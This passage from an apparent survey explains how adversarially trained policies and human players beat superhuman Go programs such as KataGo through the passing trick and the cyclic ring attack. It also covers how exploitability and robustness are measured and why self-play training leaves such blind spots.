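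In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced the hand-written poker rule with a learned one that works in many games. Their attacker, ISMCTS-BR, trains an AlphaZero-style network against a frozen victim and uses the victim's own policy to predict its moves during the search. They first tested it on small games where they could calculate an exact best response. Against rough approximations of equilibrium play, it won between 95% and 99.9% of what the exact best response would have won. It did less well in no-limit hold'em, winning 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of the program Slumbot, while local best response, with well-chosen restrictions, had won 4,020 from the original.

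In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they trained the value head. One version won 23% of its games against the other, which puts it 207 Elo points lower. But ISMCTS-BR won about 20% of games against the lower-rated version and 40% against the higher-rated one, and the researchers concluded that the lower-rated version was less exploitable. This is weaker evidence than the table of poker results, because a copy of either version would have won 50% of its games against the original. Neither result therefore proves that the version is exploitable, and the difference may only reflect how easily the attacker learned.

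Timbers and colleagues raised the win rate to around 90% with a better training schedule, which started the attacker against AlphaZero with a single search simulation per move and moved up in steps to 800. Wang and colleagues give the published results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits, and estimate that at 800 visits this AlphaZero was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. By the formula above, its exploitability is at least 0.8 without search and at least 0.3 at 800 visits.

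### What an attack costs

Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker against two policies in Leduc poker, a toy game: one that always folded and one that roughly approximated equilibrium play. Their exploitabilities were almost the same, 1 and 1.01, but the second policy was harder for the attacker to exploit. In Go, exploitability may not even separate good programs from bad ones. A perfect player would probably beat every existing program almost every time, so all of them would score close to 1. It is more useful to compare how much effort an attacker needs to beat each program.

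Researchers therefore have to report compute per move and access as well as training compute. Without a limit on compute per move, an attacker can run the victim's own program with a deeper search. And an attacker who can read the victim's weights can copy them and win half its games without any training, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

Access to the victim's policy can also make an attack look more practical than it is. With 56 bet sizes, local best response may query that policy more than 74,000 times for every decision, which no opponent at a poker table could do. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone who didn't know Hyperborean's complete strategy in advance could win the full 135 from it. Timbers and colleagues note that an attacker with less access can train a substitute for the victim's policy. This attack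 is weaker, but its winnings are still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Even training compute depends on what one counts. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program for 563 GPU-days and beat it with an adversary trained for 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% as much compute. That is the fair figure for an attacker who starts from nothing. But 2,223 of those GPU-days went into an earlier adversary, built to attack KataGo, which the team used as a starting point. For an attacker who can download that adversary, it is fair to count only the additional training, which took about 73% as much compute as the victim's.

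Beating a victim with little training compute still doesn't prove that an attacker has exploited anything, because a more efficient training method might produce a stronger player with less compute. Wang and colleagues therefore also look for a non-transitive triangle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. A generally stronger player would have beaten the amateurs too. Elo ratings can't represent this triangle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. The test can miss exploits, because an adversary that exploits a weakness in its victim but also plays well in general would beat the amateurs.

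### Three yardsticks for robustness

Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness that don't require anyone to compute a best response.

Human robustness means that the program makes no game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. In the formal version, an all-knowing observer picks a moment at which a person of ordinary skill takes over some of the program's decisions. The program fails if the person, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moment because people could not be expected to foresee where a superhuman program will go wrong. The word "intentionally" rules out lucky habits, such as some beginners' tendency to rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may happen to block an attack. The definition applies only to a stated set of opponents, since one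 could always invent an opponent that resigns whenever a human takes over.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a chosen level $p$, it is

$$C_p(\pi_\nu) = \min \{\, \text{training compute of } \pi_\alpha : \pi_\alpha \text{ wins at least a share } 1-p \,\},$$

where the adversary may use no more compute per move than the victim. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so any real attack gives only an upper bound on this cost. At the 50% level, the cost can't exceed that of the victim's own training, because an attacker could repeat that training and produce an equal player.

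Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's results against the adversary improve when it searches for longer. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the victim's improvement against a copy of itself whose search time stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, it is not correcting the error that the adversary exploits.

An agent can do well on one measure of robustness and badly on others. For example, one adversary induces KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo does fairly well on inference compute, because more search largely protects it from this attack. It does badly compared with humans, who would not give away the stones, and on training compute, because the attack used only 6% as much compute as training KataGo did.

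### What a failed attack proves

Lisý and Bowling also tested a poker program that distinguished every possible hand but considered only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all in. An exact best response limited to the same options would have won 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response lost 536 with those options, a result that would have made the program look safe on its own, but won 2,403 when it could use other bet sizes.

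Trained attackers can also stop improving while the victim is still exploitable. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against a version of KataGo that they had hardened against attacks, and its win rate levelled off at 4% when the victim used 4,096 visits. Another adversary, trained with about five times as much compute, won 59% against the same network at the same number of visits.

A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit on an agent's exploitability, because the attack itself may have been too weak. The failure is better evidence of robustness if the same method has beaten similar undefended agents, or has come close to the exact exploitability in games small enough to compute it.

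## How superhuman Go programs were beaten, by a trained adversary and by people

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo with victim-play, which trains an adversary against a frozen victim. Gleave and colleagues had used the same method on the simulated robots. The adversary learned only from positions in which it was to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The robot adversaries acted without looking ahead, which would be a severe disadvantage in Go, so Wang's team built its attack on KataGo's own training code and changed the part of the search that predicts the opponent's replies.

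### Searching with the victim's own replies

AlphaZero-style search normally uses the program's own network to predict the opponent's moves, which suits self-play. An adversary that searched this way would choose its moves as if the victim played like the adversary, so it would miss moves that work only because of the victim's mistakes.

In adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), the victim's network supplies the victim's moves. When a playout reaches a position $s$ where the victim is to move, the sampling variant, A-MCTS-S, draws a move at random from the victim's policy head,

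$$a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),$$

and follows it down the tree. At the adversary's turns, the search goes to the child with the highest score, as an ordinary program does. The visit counts and average values in that score leave out unfinished positions where the victim is to move, because the adversary's network has never trained on them.

Suppose the adversary has a trap that wins if the victim ignores it and loses if the victim defends, and the victim's policy head gives the defence a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that finds the defence models the victim as playing it, so it values the trap near −1 and drops it. A-MCTS-S values the trap at $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-1) = 0.96$.

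Sampling from the policy head accurately models a victim that plays without search, but a victim that searches may find a defence that the sampling misses. The recursive variant, A-MCTS-R, instead simulates the victim's full search at each victim turn in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary with 600 visits per move would need about 2.5 million network evaluations to choose one move against a victim with 4,096 visits.

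The team trained with the sampling variant, which takes less compute, even against victims that searched deeply. This worked well, perhaps because the adversary's value head learned from real results against those victims, regardless of what the search assumed about their replies. Still, in five games against KataGo with a million visits, that assumption led the adversary to make a mistake in a winning position and lose. Simulating only 10 visits for the victim corrected the mistake in two of the five positions, and simulating 100,000 corrected it in all five.

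### A random start and a ladder of victims

A network with random weights loses every game to a strong program, so it cannot learn from wins and losses alone. Starting from a copy of KataGo would have avoided this, but a gray-box attacker cannot read KataGo's weights. Wang and colleagues also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to search for weaknesses, whereas a copy might have become a stronger Go player instead.

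KataGo's training method helped the adversary learn from its early defeats. The method also trains the network to predict extra quantities, such as which player will own each point of the board, and the network can learn these as well from a lost game as from a won one. The adversary also trained on a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against a weak one and move on whenever it won more than half its games.

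In the longer of the two main runs, the adversary faced 11 networks in turn, all playing without search. It then faced only the strongest of them, as that network's search increased in 17 steps from 2 to 131,072 visits per move. For these steps, the team raised the required win rate to 75%.

The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim's, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth as much computation. Training compute went mainly to running the victim. This adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had learned from, but used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training.

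### The passing trick

The first run was shorter and trained the adversary only against victims playing without search. It took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train the strongest KataGo network, which the team estimated at 15,881 GPU-days or more. The resulting adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network playing without search.

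This adversary takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them. By human conventions the scattered stones are dead and KataGo is far ahead. KataGo passes, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones stay on the board, so KataGo scores nothing for the empty areas they touch, while the adversary scores its whole corner.

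In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. In the other three it kept playing and won. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Its predicted winning margin averaged 135 points, although one more pass would make it lose by an average of 86.

Some Go players objected that KataGo passes early because its developers made it behave politely towards people, who stop when the result is clear. KataGo does have options for this, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. The network also receives the rules as an input, and the rules used in these games were at least as common in its training as any other set, so KataGo misplayed the game it had trained for. The objection still has some merit, since KataGo had outplayed its opponent on the board and lost only because of the scoring rules.

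The passing trick is also poor evidence about superhuman play, because a small amount of search by KataGo is enough to stop it. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15% of games with the sampling search and 88% with the recursive one. At 16 visits, it won only 8% even with the recursive search, and at 32 it could no longer exploit KataGo. Without search, KataGo's network is vulnerable to much cruder tricks. A hard-coded opponent that placed stones at random as near the edge as possible won 45% of its games as White, mostly because of komi.

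To block the trick, the team changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. With 2,048 visits per move, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

The patch introduced a new flaw. In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player moves there first loses their stones, so neither should play there. The patched program sometimes has to move there anyway. In one such position, the original KataGo would pass and win by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play and lost by 25.5. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to create these positions. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

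### The cyclic attack

The longer training run, against the patched program, produced the cyclic attack, in which the adversary leads KataGo into building a ring-shaped group and then captures it. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100. An earlier version, with a little over half that training, won 94% of games against the patched program when the latter used 4,096 visits per move. The table gives results for the final adversary, which used 600 visits per move.

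| Victim | Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo with the passing patch | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo with the passing patch | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did as well against the original program as against the patched one it had trained on, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch. The win rates against very deep search are less precise, since 72% over 50 games has a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 84%. To finish these games in reasonable time, the team split KataGo's search across many parallel threads (1,024 at 10 million visits), which makes a program somewhat weaker at a given visit count. All these results are for a network from before December 2022, when KataGo's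 developers began including cyclic positions in its training.

Wang and colleagues estimated indirectly how far this version of KataGo was beyond human players. ELF OpenGo, another open-source program, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and the team used games between programs to link KataGo's rating to that result. On this estimate, KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits, and at 512 it is over 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human. The estimate assumes that ratings are transitive, which the attack shows is false in general, but it is still a reasonable guide to how KataGo would do against strong players who don't know the exploit.

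### How a ring dies

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game on the project's web page *Game analysis*. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary plays White, and the patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. White's first moves are poor, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage in this position.

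At move 20, White starts to build a small group, which would normally be judged dead, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere, White plays close to the edge and lets KataGo take control of the centre. Pelrine suspected that this made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves in the centre, because it was already so strong there.

From move 74, White uses the dead stones to help trap the ring of KataGo stones around them, surrounding the ring from the outside over more than a hundred moves. KataGo can still save the ring, and win by a huge margin, until White plays move 189. Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for a few months might find a saving move. The game continues for another 109 moves after move 189, and White wins by 83.5 points.

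In such games KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. Sometimes it swings sharply up and down first. In one game at 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at its next turn, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the following move. The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

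The adversary gives away most of the board to set up this plan, so it loses heavily if the plan fails. In ten sample games at 4,096 visits on another project page, *Cyclic attack*, the adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5. Pelrine examined ten of the adversary's defeats and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in all of them. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but let it escape, in some cases because it searched on the assumption that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, though often with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

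### How the adversary came to play this way

The adversary learned the ring during training, without anyone programming it in. Pelrine traced how the ring developed by sampling games throughout training. At first the adversary had no consistent plan and won because weak versions of KataGo miscounted liberties in various ways. About 40% of the way through training, it was getting KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo's losing move was often an attempt to connect two of its groups, which filled one of its last two liberties.

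This plan beat strong networks playing without search, but almost never beat KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also became less effective against one of the weakest networks in the curriculum. Like human beginners, that network often made unnecessary defensive moves, which sometimes saved the group by accident.

The ring became the adversary's usual target about halfway through training. At first, the adversary's captures came only a move or two after KataGo's decisive mistake, so a program that looked ahead could avoid them. Towards the end of training, the adversary learned to set traps that took more moves to complete, and its win rate against victims that used search rose sharply.

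The adversaries learned very little ordinary Go. Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors and a novice at the game, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to the project page *Human games*. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The team let the public play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

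These games were an imperfect test because the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. With a better model of each person, the adversary might have done a little better, but probably not enough to play competently against people, since it did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

### What more search can and cannot do

A program with unlimited search would never lose a won position, so it matters how much search KataGo would need in practice. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each game from which it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions with 50,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000.

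These games came from an earlier adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary sets traps that KataGo would have to spot further in advance. Pelrine compared 25 games won by each version, the earlier one against KataGo with 1,600 visits and the final one against KataGo with 10 million. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win in games against the earlier version, and 8.4 moves after it in games against the final one. Two extra moves can make a large difference, since the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move.

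The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but at any practical level an attacker can still win most games.

The adversary performed best when it searched with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more visits brought no improvement. Its advantage comes from predicting KataGo's mistakes.

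### Other programs

Wang and colleagues tested whether the exploit depended on accidents of KataGo's weights by playing the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two independently trained programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Both programs played at settings strong enough to win most games against KataGo at 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it was often wrong about what its opponent would do. An adversary that loses to novices should never beat either program, so even these low win rates are good evidence that both share KataGo's weakness. They also show that the adversary's method was closely tuned to KataGo.

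### A person learns the exploit

A human attacker can adjust to each opponent, and Pelrine was far better than the trained adversary at beating other programs. Pelrine, a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, studied the adversary's game records, worked out the general method and then played without computer help.

He first places a small group of his own stones so that the program will surround it with a ring. He then surrounds the ring, loosely enough that the program does not react, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

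Pelrine's main test was against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available to play on KGS. It used a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games. In the fifteenth he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then played the same program in handicap games, in which the weaker player places extra stones on the board before the stronger one begins. He gave the program three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. The ring was harder to arrange because the program's stones surrounded his inner group from the start. The program could have escaped through several gaps in his encirclement, but it did not use any of them.

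Pelrine also beat Leela Zero with the same method, winning at 100,000 visits per move and in six of nine games at 4,096 visits. The trained adversary had won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero. Pelrine's results suggest that the adversary usually lost more because it predicted Leela Zero's replies poorly than because Leela Zero could resist the exploit.

Others have confirmed most of these results. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reproduced both the passing trick and the cyclic attack. Go players outside the team have used the cyclic attack by hand to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. FineArt is a closed system from the Chinese company Tencent, so attackers can evidently learn an exploit from an open program and use it on one whose network they can't access.

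The human wins show that a player can carry out the attack without the trained adversary's advantages, which were two thousand GPU-days of practice against one frozen opponent and the ability to run that opponent's network during the game. Pelrine had neither, but he did need to be good at Go, because the plan also involves holding territory and closing an encirclement at the right time. Nobody has shown that a beginner could do the same. Still, he needed far less skill than it would take to beat KataGo in an ordinary game, which even the best professionals could not do.

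### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one in Seoul. Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to do so. 천 (2026) wrote in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin was the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a handicap.

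Shin placed two stones before KataGo's first move in every game. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

Shin lost the first game heavily, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. He planned to protect the lead the two stones gave him. In the second game he chose a long, standard opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo counterattacked so strongly in the middle of the game that Shin thought he was losing, but he found the right reply and played the endgame precisely.

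The deciding game had no violent fighting, according to 观察者网's report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin built up territory, attacked at move 80 to gain more, and then checked the score repeatedly while he finished the game. He won by playing very well from a favourable position, and none of these accounts describes a ring or any other trick.

The handicap put Shin 18.5 points ahead at the start of the third game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. That estimate presumably applies only if Shin plays as well as KataGo, because KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who received two stones, and people in the Go world thought even one win would be a good result for Shin. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they suggest that two stones and a time advantage bring the best human roughly level with KataGo.

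김 (2026) reports in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신* that Shin had chosen the two-stone handicap himself and did not think he had beaten the AI. Shin said that games on equal terms were still too hard for humans, even at their best, and that he had mainly gained confidence that he could narrow the gap.

Shin's victory is therefore consistent with calling KataGo superhuman, if the word means that it would beat anyone who tried to outplay it on equal terms. Pelrine's victories are also consistent with that definition, because he didn't try to outplay it. But they refute the stronger claim, easily read into the word, that no human can beat KataGo. They also show that its judgment isn't superhuman in every position, since it repeatedly missed defences that a much weaker player would find.

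The two handicaps show that a single rating is a poor measure of a program with such a flaw. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo, while a strong amateur who knew the exploit could give a version of it nine stones and still win. The comparison is loose because the programs were different, and by the time Shin played, KataGo's developers had spent more than three years trying to remove the weakness that Pelrine had used.

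## Why self-play leaves blind spots

KataGo learned from millions of games against an opponent that was trying to beat it, but it did not learn to defend a large ring of stones. Researchers have attributed this to the rarity of rings in its training games, a shortcut its network seems to use to judge groups, and the way self-play chooses opponents. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions about which flaws will appear and what would remove them.

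### Positions that self-play rarely produces

A program trained by self-play learns about the positions its own games reach. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large rings of stones whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news.

Self-play can also reinforce a mistake. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the search is unlikely to choose moves for the other side that attack it. The ring then survives, and the value head trains on a result that supports the wrong estimate.

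Other rare patterns cause similar trouble. Programs used to make mistakes in Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a very complicated opening that requires some unusual moves. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's developers fixed this by adding a large collection of variations to its training, but other programs still play some of those variations badly. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small AlphaZero-style network on 2.5 million self-play games and found that it misjudged rare patterns. In one problem, it gave a probability of 13% to the move that eventually solved the problem and 24% to a slower move. One version of the solver spent about 300,000 simulations on the slower move.

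Rarity can't be the whole explanation, however. Almost every middle-game position in Go is new to KataGo, yet it plays most of them superbly because it can apply what it learned from other positions. Something must stop its knowledge of ordinary groups from carrying over to ring-shaped ones.

### Counting round a ring

Wu suggests that the network learned a method of counting liberties that works on every shape except a large ring. KataGo's network is convolutional, so most layers calculate new values for each point from the 3-by-3 block around it, and information moves about one point per layer. To judge a long chain of stones, the network could pass running totals along it from one stone to the next, adding each stone's liberties on the way.

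Number the stones along the chain, and let $\ell_i$ be the liberties credited to stone $i$, with each liberty credited to one stone only. After $t$ layers, the total at stone $i$ is

$$c_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \ell_{i-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{t} \ell_{i+j} .$$

In a line of stones, both sums stop growing when they reach the ends, and the total at every stone is correct. In a ring, the sums keep growing because there are no ends.

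The smallest ring has eight stones around a single point. Suppose it has three liberties, each credited to a different stone. If the stones were in a line, each would end up with a total of 3. In the ring, a stone with no liberties of its own has a total of 6 after eight layers, because each liberty has reached it from both directions and been counted twice. The total rises to 12 after sixteen layers and 18 after twenty-four. The KataGo network that Wang's team attacked has 40 blocks with two such layers each, enough for a total to travel four times round a ring of 20 stones.

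A correct method would have to record which stones a total already includes. Programmers sometimes forget this step when writing code to explore a graph, and their code then works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Keeping the record would use some of the neural network's capacity and would almost never change the result of a training game.

In practice, the eight-stone ring causes no trouble. KataGo's first layer covers a 5-by-5 block, which is large enough to contain the whole shape. Small rings around eyes are also extremely common in training, and the network has to recognise eyes anyway. Wu's hypothesis predicts errors only for rings too large for a few layers to cover.

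Miscounted liberties alone can't explain KataGo's mistakes, because Wu designed the network to receive as input exactly which stones have one, two or three liberties. The network therefore has the correct count shortly before a capture, yet its estimate of its winning chances often drops sharply only one move before the ring is captured.

A miscount of eyes could explain this, since a group with two eyes is alive however few liberties it has. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu wrote that the same misjudgement seems to occur with eyes and recommended investigating eyes first. By the formula above, a single eye would be enough to cause the error, because a stone on the far side of the ring would receive a count of one eye from each direction, for a total of two.

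Wu found good evidence that the ring itself matters. He edited positions so that the surrounding group no longer linked back to itself, although the stones inside were still surrounded. The misjudgement consistently disappeared, whether the group's liberties were outside it or shared with the stones inside. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he reports that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero also had great trouble with rings, so the error isn't specific to one training run.

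Players in another thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, noticed what looked like the opposite mistake. KataGo could have killed a large ring belonging to the adversary, but played elsewhere or started a complicated ko fight. Overcounting would produce this mistake too, because it makes a ring of either colour look safe.

Wu was over 70% confident that the main cause was a convolutional network combined with scarce data. The convolutional part now looks less important, because Tseng and colleagues later found that a cyclic attack also beats a program built on a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly instead of passing it from neighbour to neighbour. A transformer might still learn the same faulty count, though.

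### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error in KataGo's activations. They took three positions with a large ring and altered each as little as possible so that the ring was no longer complete, in one case by swapping the colour of a single stone. The changes did not affect the best move or the fate of any group, and they shifted the score by at most one point. Yet in the two positions where the ring was already doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered boards very differently.

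Each layer of the network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one value for every point on the board. At layer 26, breaking the ring changed two or three channels across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the team kept the board fixed and compared the original network with a later one that had trained on rings. The effect was weaker when the ring was safe anyway. It disappeared in a control position where the ring was already broken and stayed broken after the researchers moved a stone.

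Given the control, these channels very likely respond to rings and not to small changes in general. But the original network and the one trained on rings already differed markedly around layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an error from an earlier layer. Because the team compared activations without altering them, the study doesn't show that these channels cause the wrong evaluation, or that they contain a count of liberties or eyes.

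### Ladders

Go networks have long had trouble with ladders, which also depend on stones far away but are much more common than large rings. A ladder begins when a chain has only one liberty left. The defender extends the chain and gains a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and the same situation repeats one step further along a diagonal. If the chain runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the attacker captures it. If it reaches a friendly stone, it escapes and leaves the attacker's stones badly exposed. The players have almost no choices along the way, but reading a ladder to its end can take about 60 moves, as xela points out in *How LZ reads out ladders*.

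Ladders are often the first tactic that Go beginners learn. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found in *ELF OpenGo* that their program learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them. Even during the program's unbeaten run against top professionals, its estimate of its position sometimes dropped suddenly, which they attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. Facebook AI (2019) tested the program on 100 ladders and concluded that it had probably learned them by brute force, one additional length at a time.

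So a network can fail to learn a simple general rule even when the pattern is common. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a similar problem with Nim, a game in which players remove counters from heaps and the winner depends on a calculation with odd and even numbers. Programs trained by self-play struggle with Nim because their networks have difficulty learning such calculations.

KataGo's developers dealt with ladders by writing a conventional routine that reads them out and gives the results to the network as inputs. This works well for ladders, but developers can write such a routine only for a flaw they already know about. Wang's team learned that Go programs had trouble with rings only after training the cyclic adversary.

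### Why search does not correct the estimate

Search can correct a wrong estimate only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. When a ring of stones is bound to be captured, the search may have to continue almost to the capture itself. Suppose that a fifth of the playouts at every position continue along the critical line. Out of a million playouts, 64 reach a depth of six moves, but only two or three reach eight. The search averages the few results that include the capture with the many more that rate the ring as safe.

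A real search adapts by sending more playouts to moves that turn out well for the player making them. But KataGo's search uses the same faulty network to predict the attacker's moves. If the ring looks safe, attacking it looks pointless, so the policy head is likely to rate the right moves near zero, and the search may need tens of thousands of playouts before it tries them. On KataGo's own turns, the value head gives almost every move a win probability above 99%, so the search has little reason to prefer a defensive one.

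Even short traps can therefore require a lot of search. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which the capture came only three moves after KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo found a winning move in none of them with 5,000 visits, in two with 50,000 and in five with 500,000. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million. One player argued in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that search could fill in many of the details if the network had even a roughly correct idea of rings.

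A long sequence of moves can also lead to mistakes, even when the right strategy is very simple. Wang's team constructed a position in which Black has several separate groups and wins by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two of the groups, Black must connect those two immediately. Otherwise, Black can connect any two. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games, probably because a single missed reply is enough to lose.

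### Training against the latest version

The method of choosing opponents can leave weaknesses even if a network can represent perfect play. In pure self-play, each new policy learns to beat the one before it:

$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi} u(\pi, \pi_t).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock and trains this way moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, but none is any less exploitable. An older method called fictitious play instead finds a best response to the average of all earlier policies:

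$$\pi_{t+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi} u\Bigl(\pi, \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} \pi_k\Bigr).$$

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the average policy converges to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, the share of each move approaches one third.

KataGo's training falls between these methods but lacks the convergence guarantee. By the end of the main run that Wu described, the network was learning from only the latest 22 million or so of 241 million training positions. To replace the current network, a new one had to win at least 100 of 200 games against it, but it did not have to beat older versions. The convergence proof also assumes exact best responses, which nobody can calculate in Go.

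Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show when it is safe to train against the latest version. They write the advantage of agent $v$ over agent $w$ as

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v, w).$$

The first two terms are ratings, and the last is a cyclic part in which each agent's gains against some opponents balance its losses against others. Any such game can provably be split this way. If the cyclic part is zero, beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones too. If it is large, an agent can keep beating its predecessor without getting better overall.

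Cycles are also easy to miss. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the stronger player. Similarly, KataGo's games against ordinary Go players showed no sign of a cycle. The cycle appeared only when researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo but lost to ordinary players.

Tian and colleagues found some evidence that ELF OpenGo lost skill during self-play. Ratings based on games between successive versions rose fairly steadily, but ratings from a tournament among versions from the whole run showed clear declines, especially between 300,000 and 400,000 training steps. This fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the program was cycling, because its strength fluctuated a lot during training.

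There is little sign that KataGo could once handle rings and later lost that ability. The early version resisted the adversary better than later ones did, but probably because it made needless defensive moves, not because it evaluated positions better.

### The spinning-top claim

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) gave a reason to hope that cycles would matter less for very strong programs. It argues that games people enjoy have few cycles among the very worst strategies, a great many among mediocre ones, and few again near perfect play. This gives them the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles.

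They prove that the middle is extremely wide. In Go, two players can exchange at least 1,000 bits of information through their moves while either can still win. Strategies can therefore identify themselves to each other, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. A suitable table creates a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. No sensible player would use any of these strategies, so the result does not apply to strong play.

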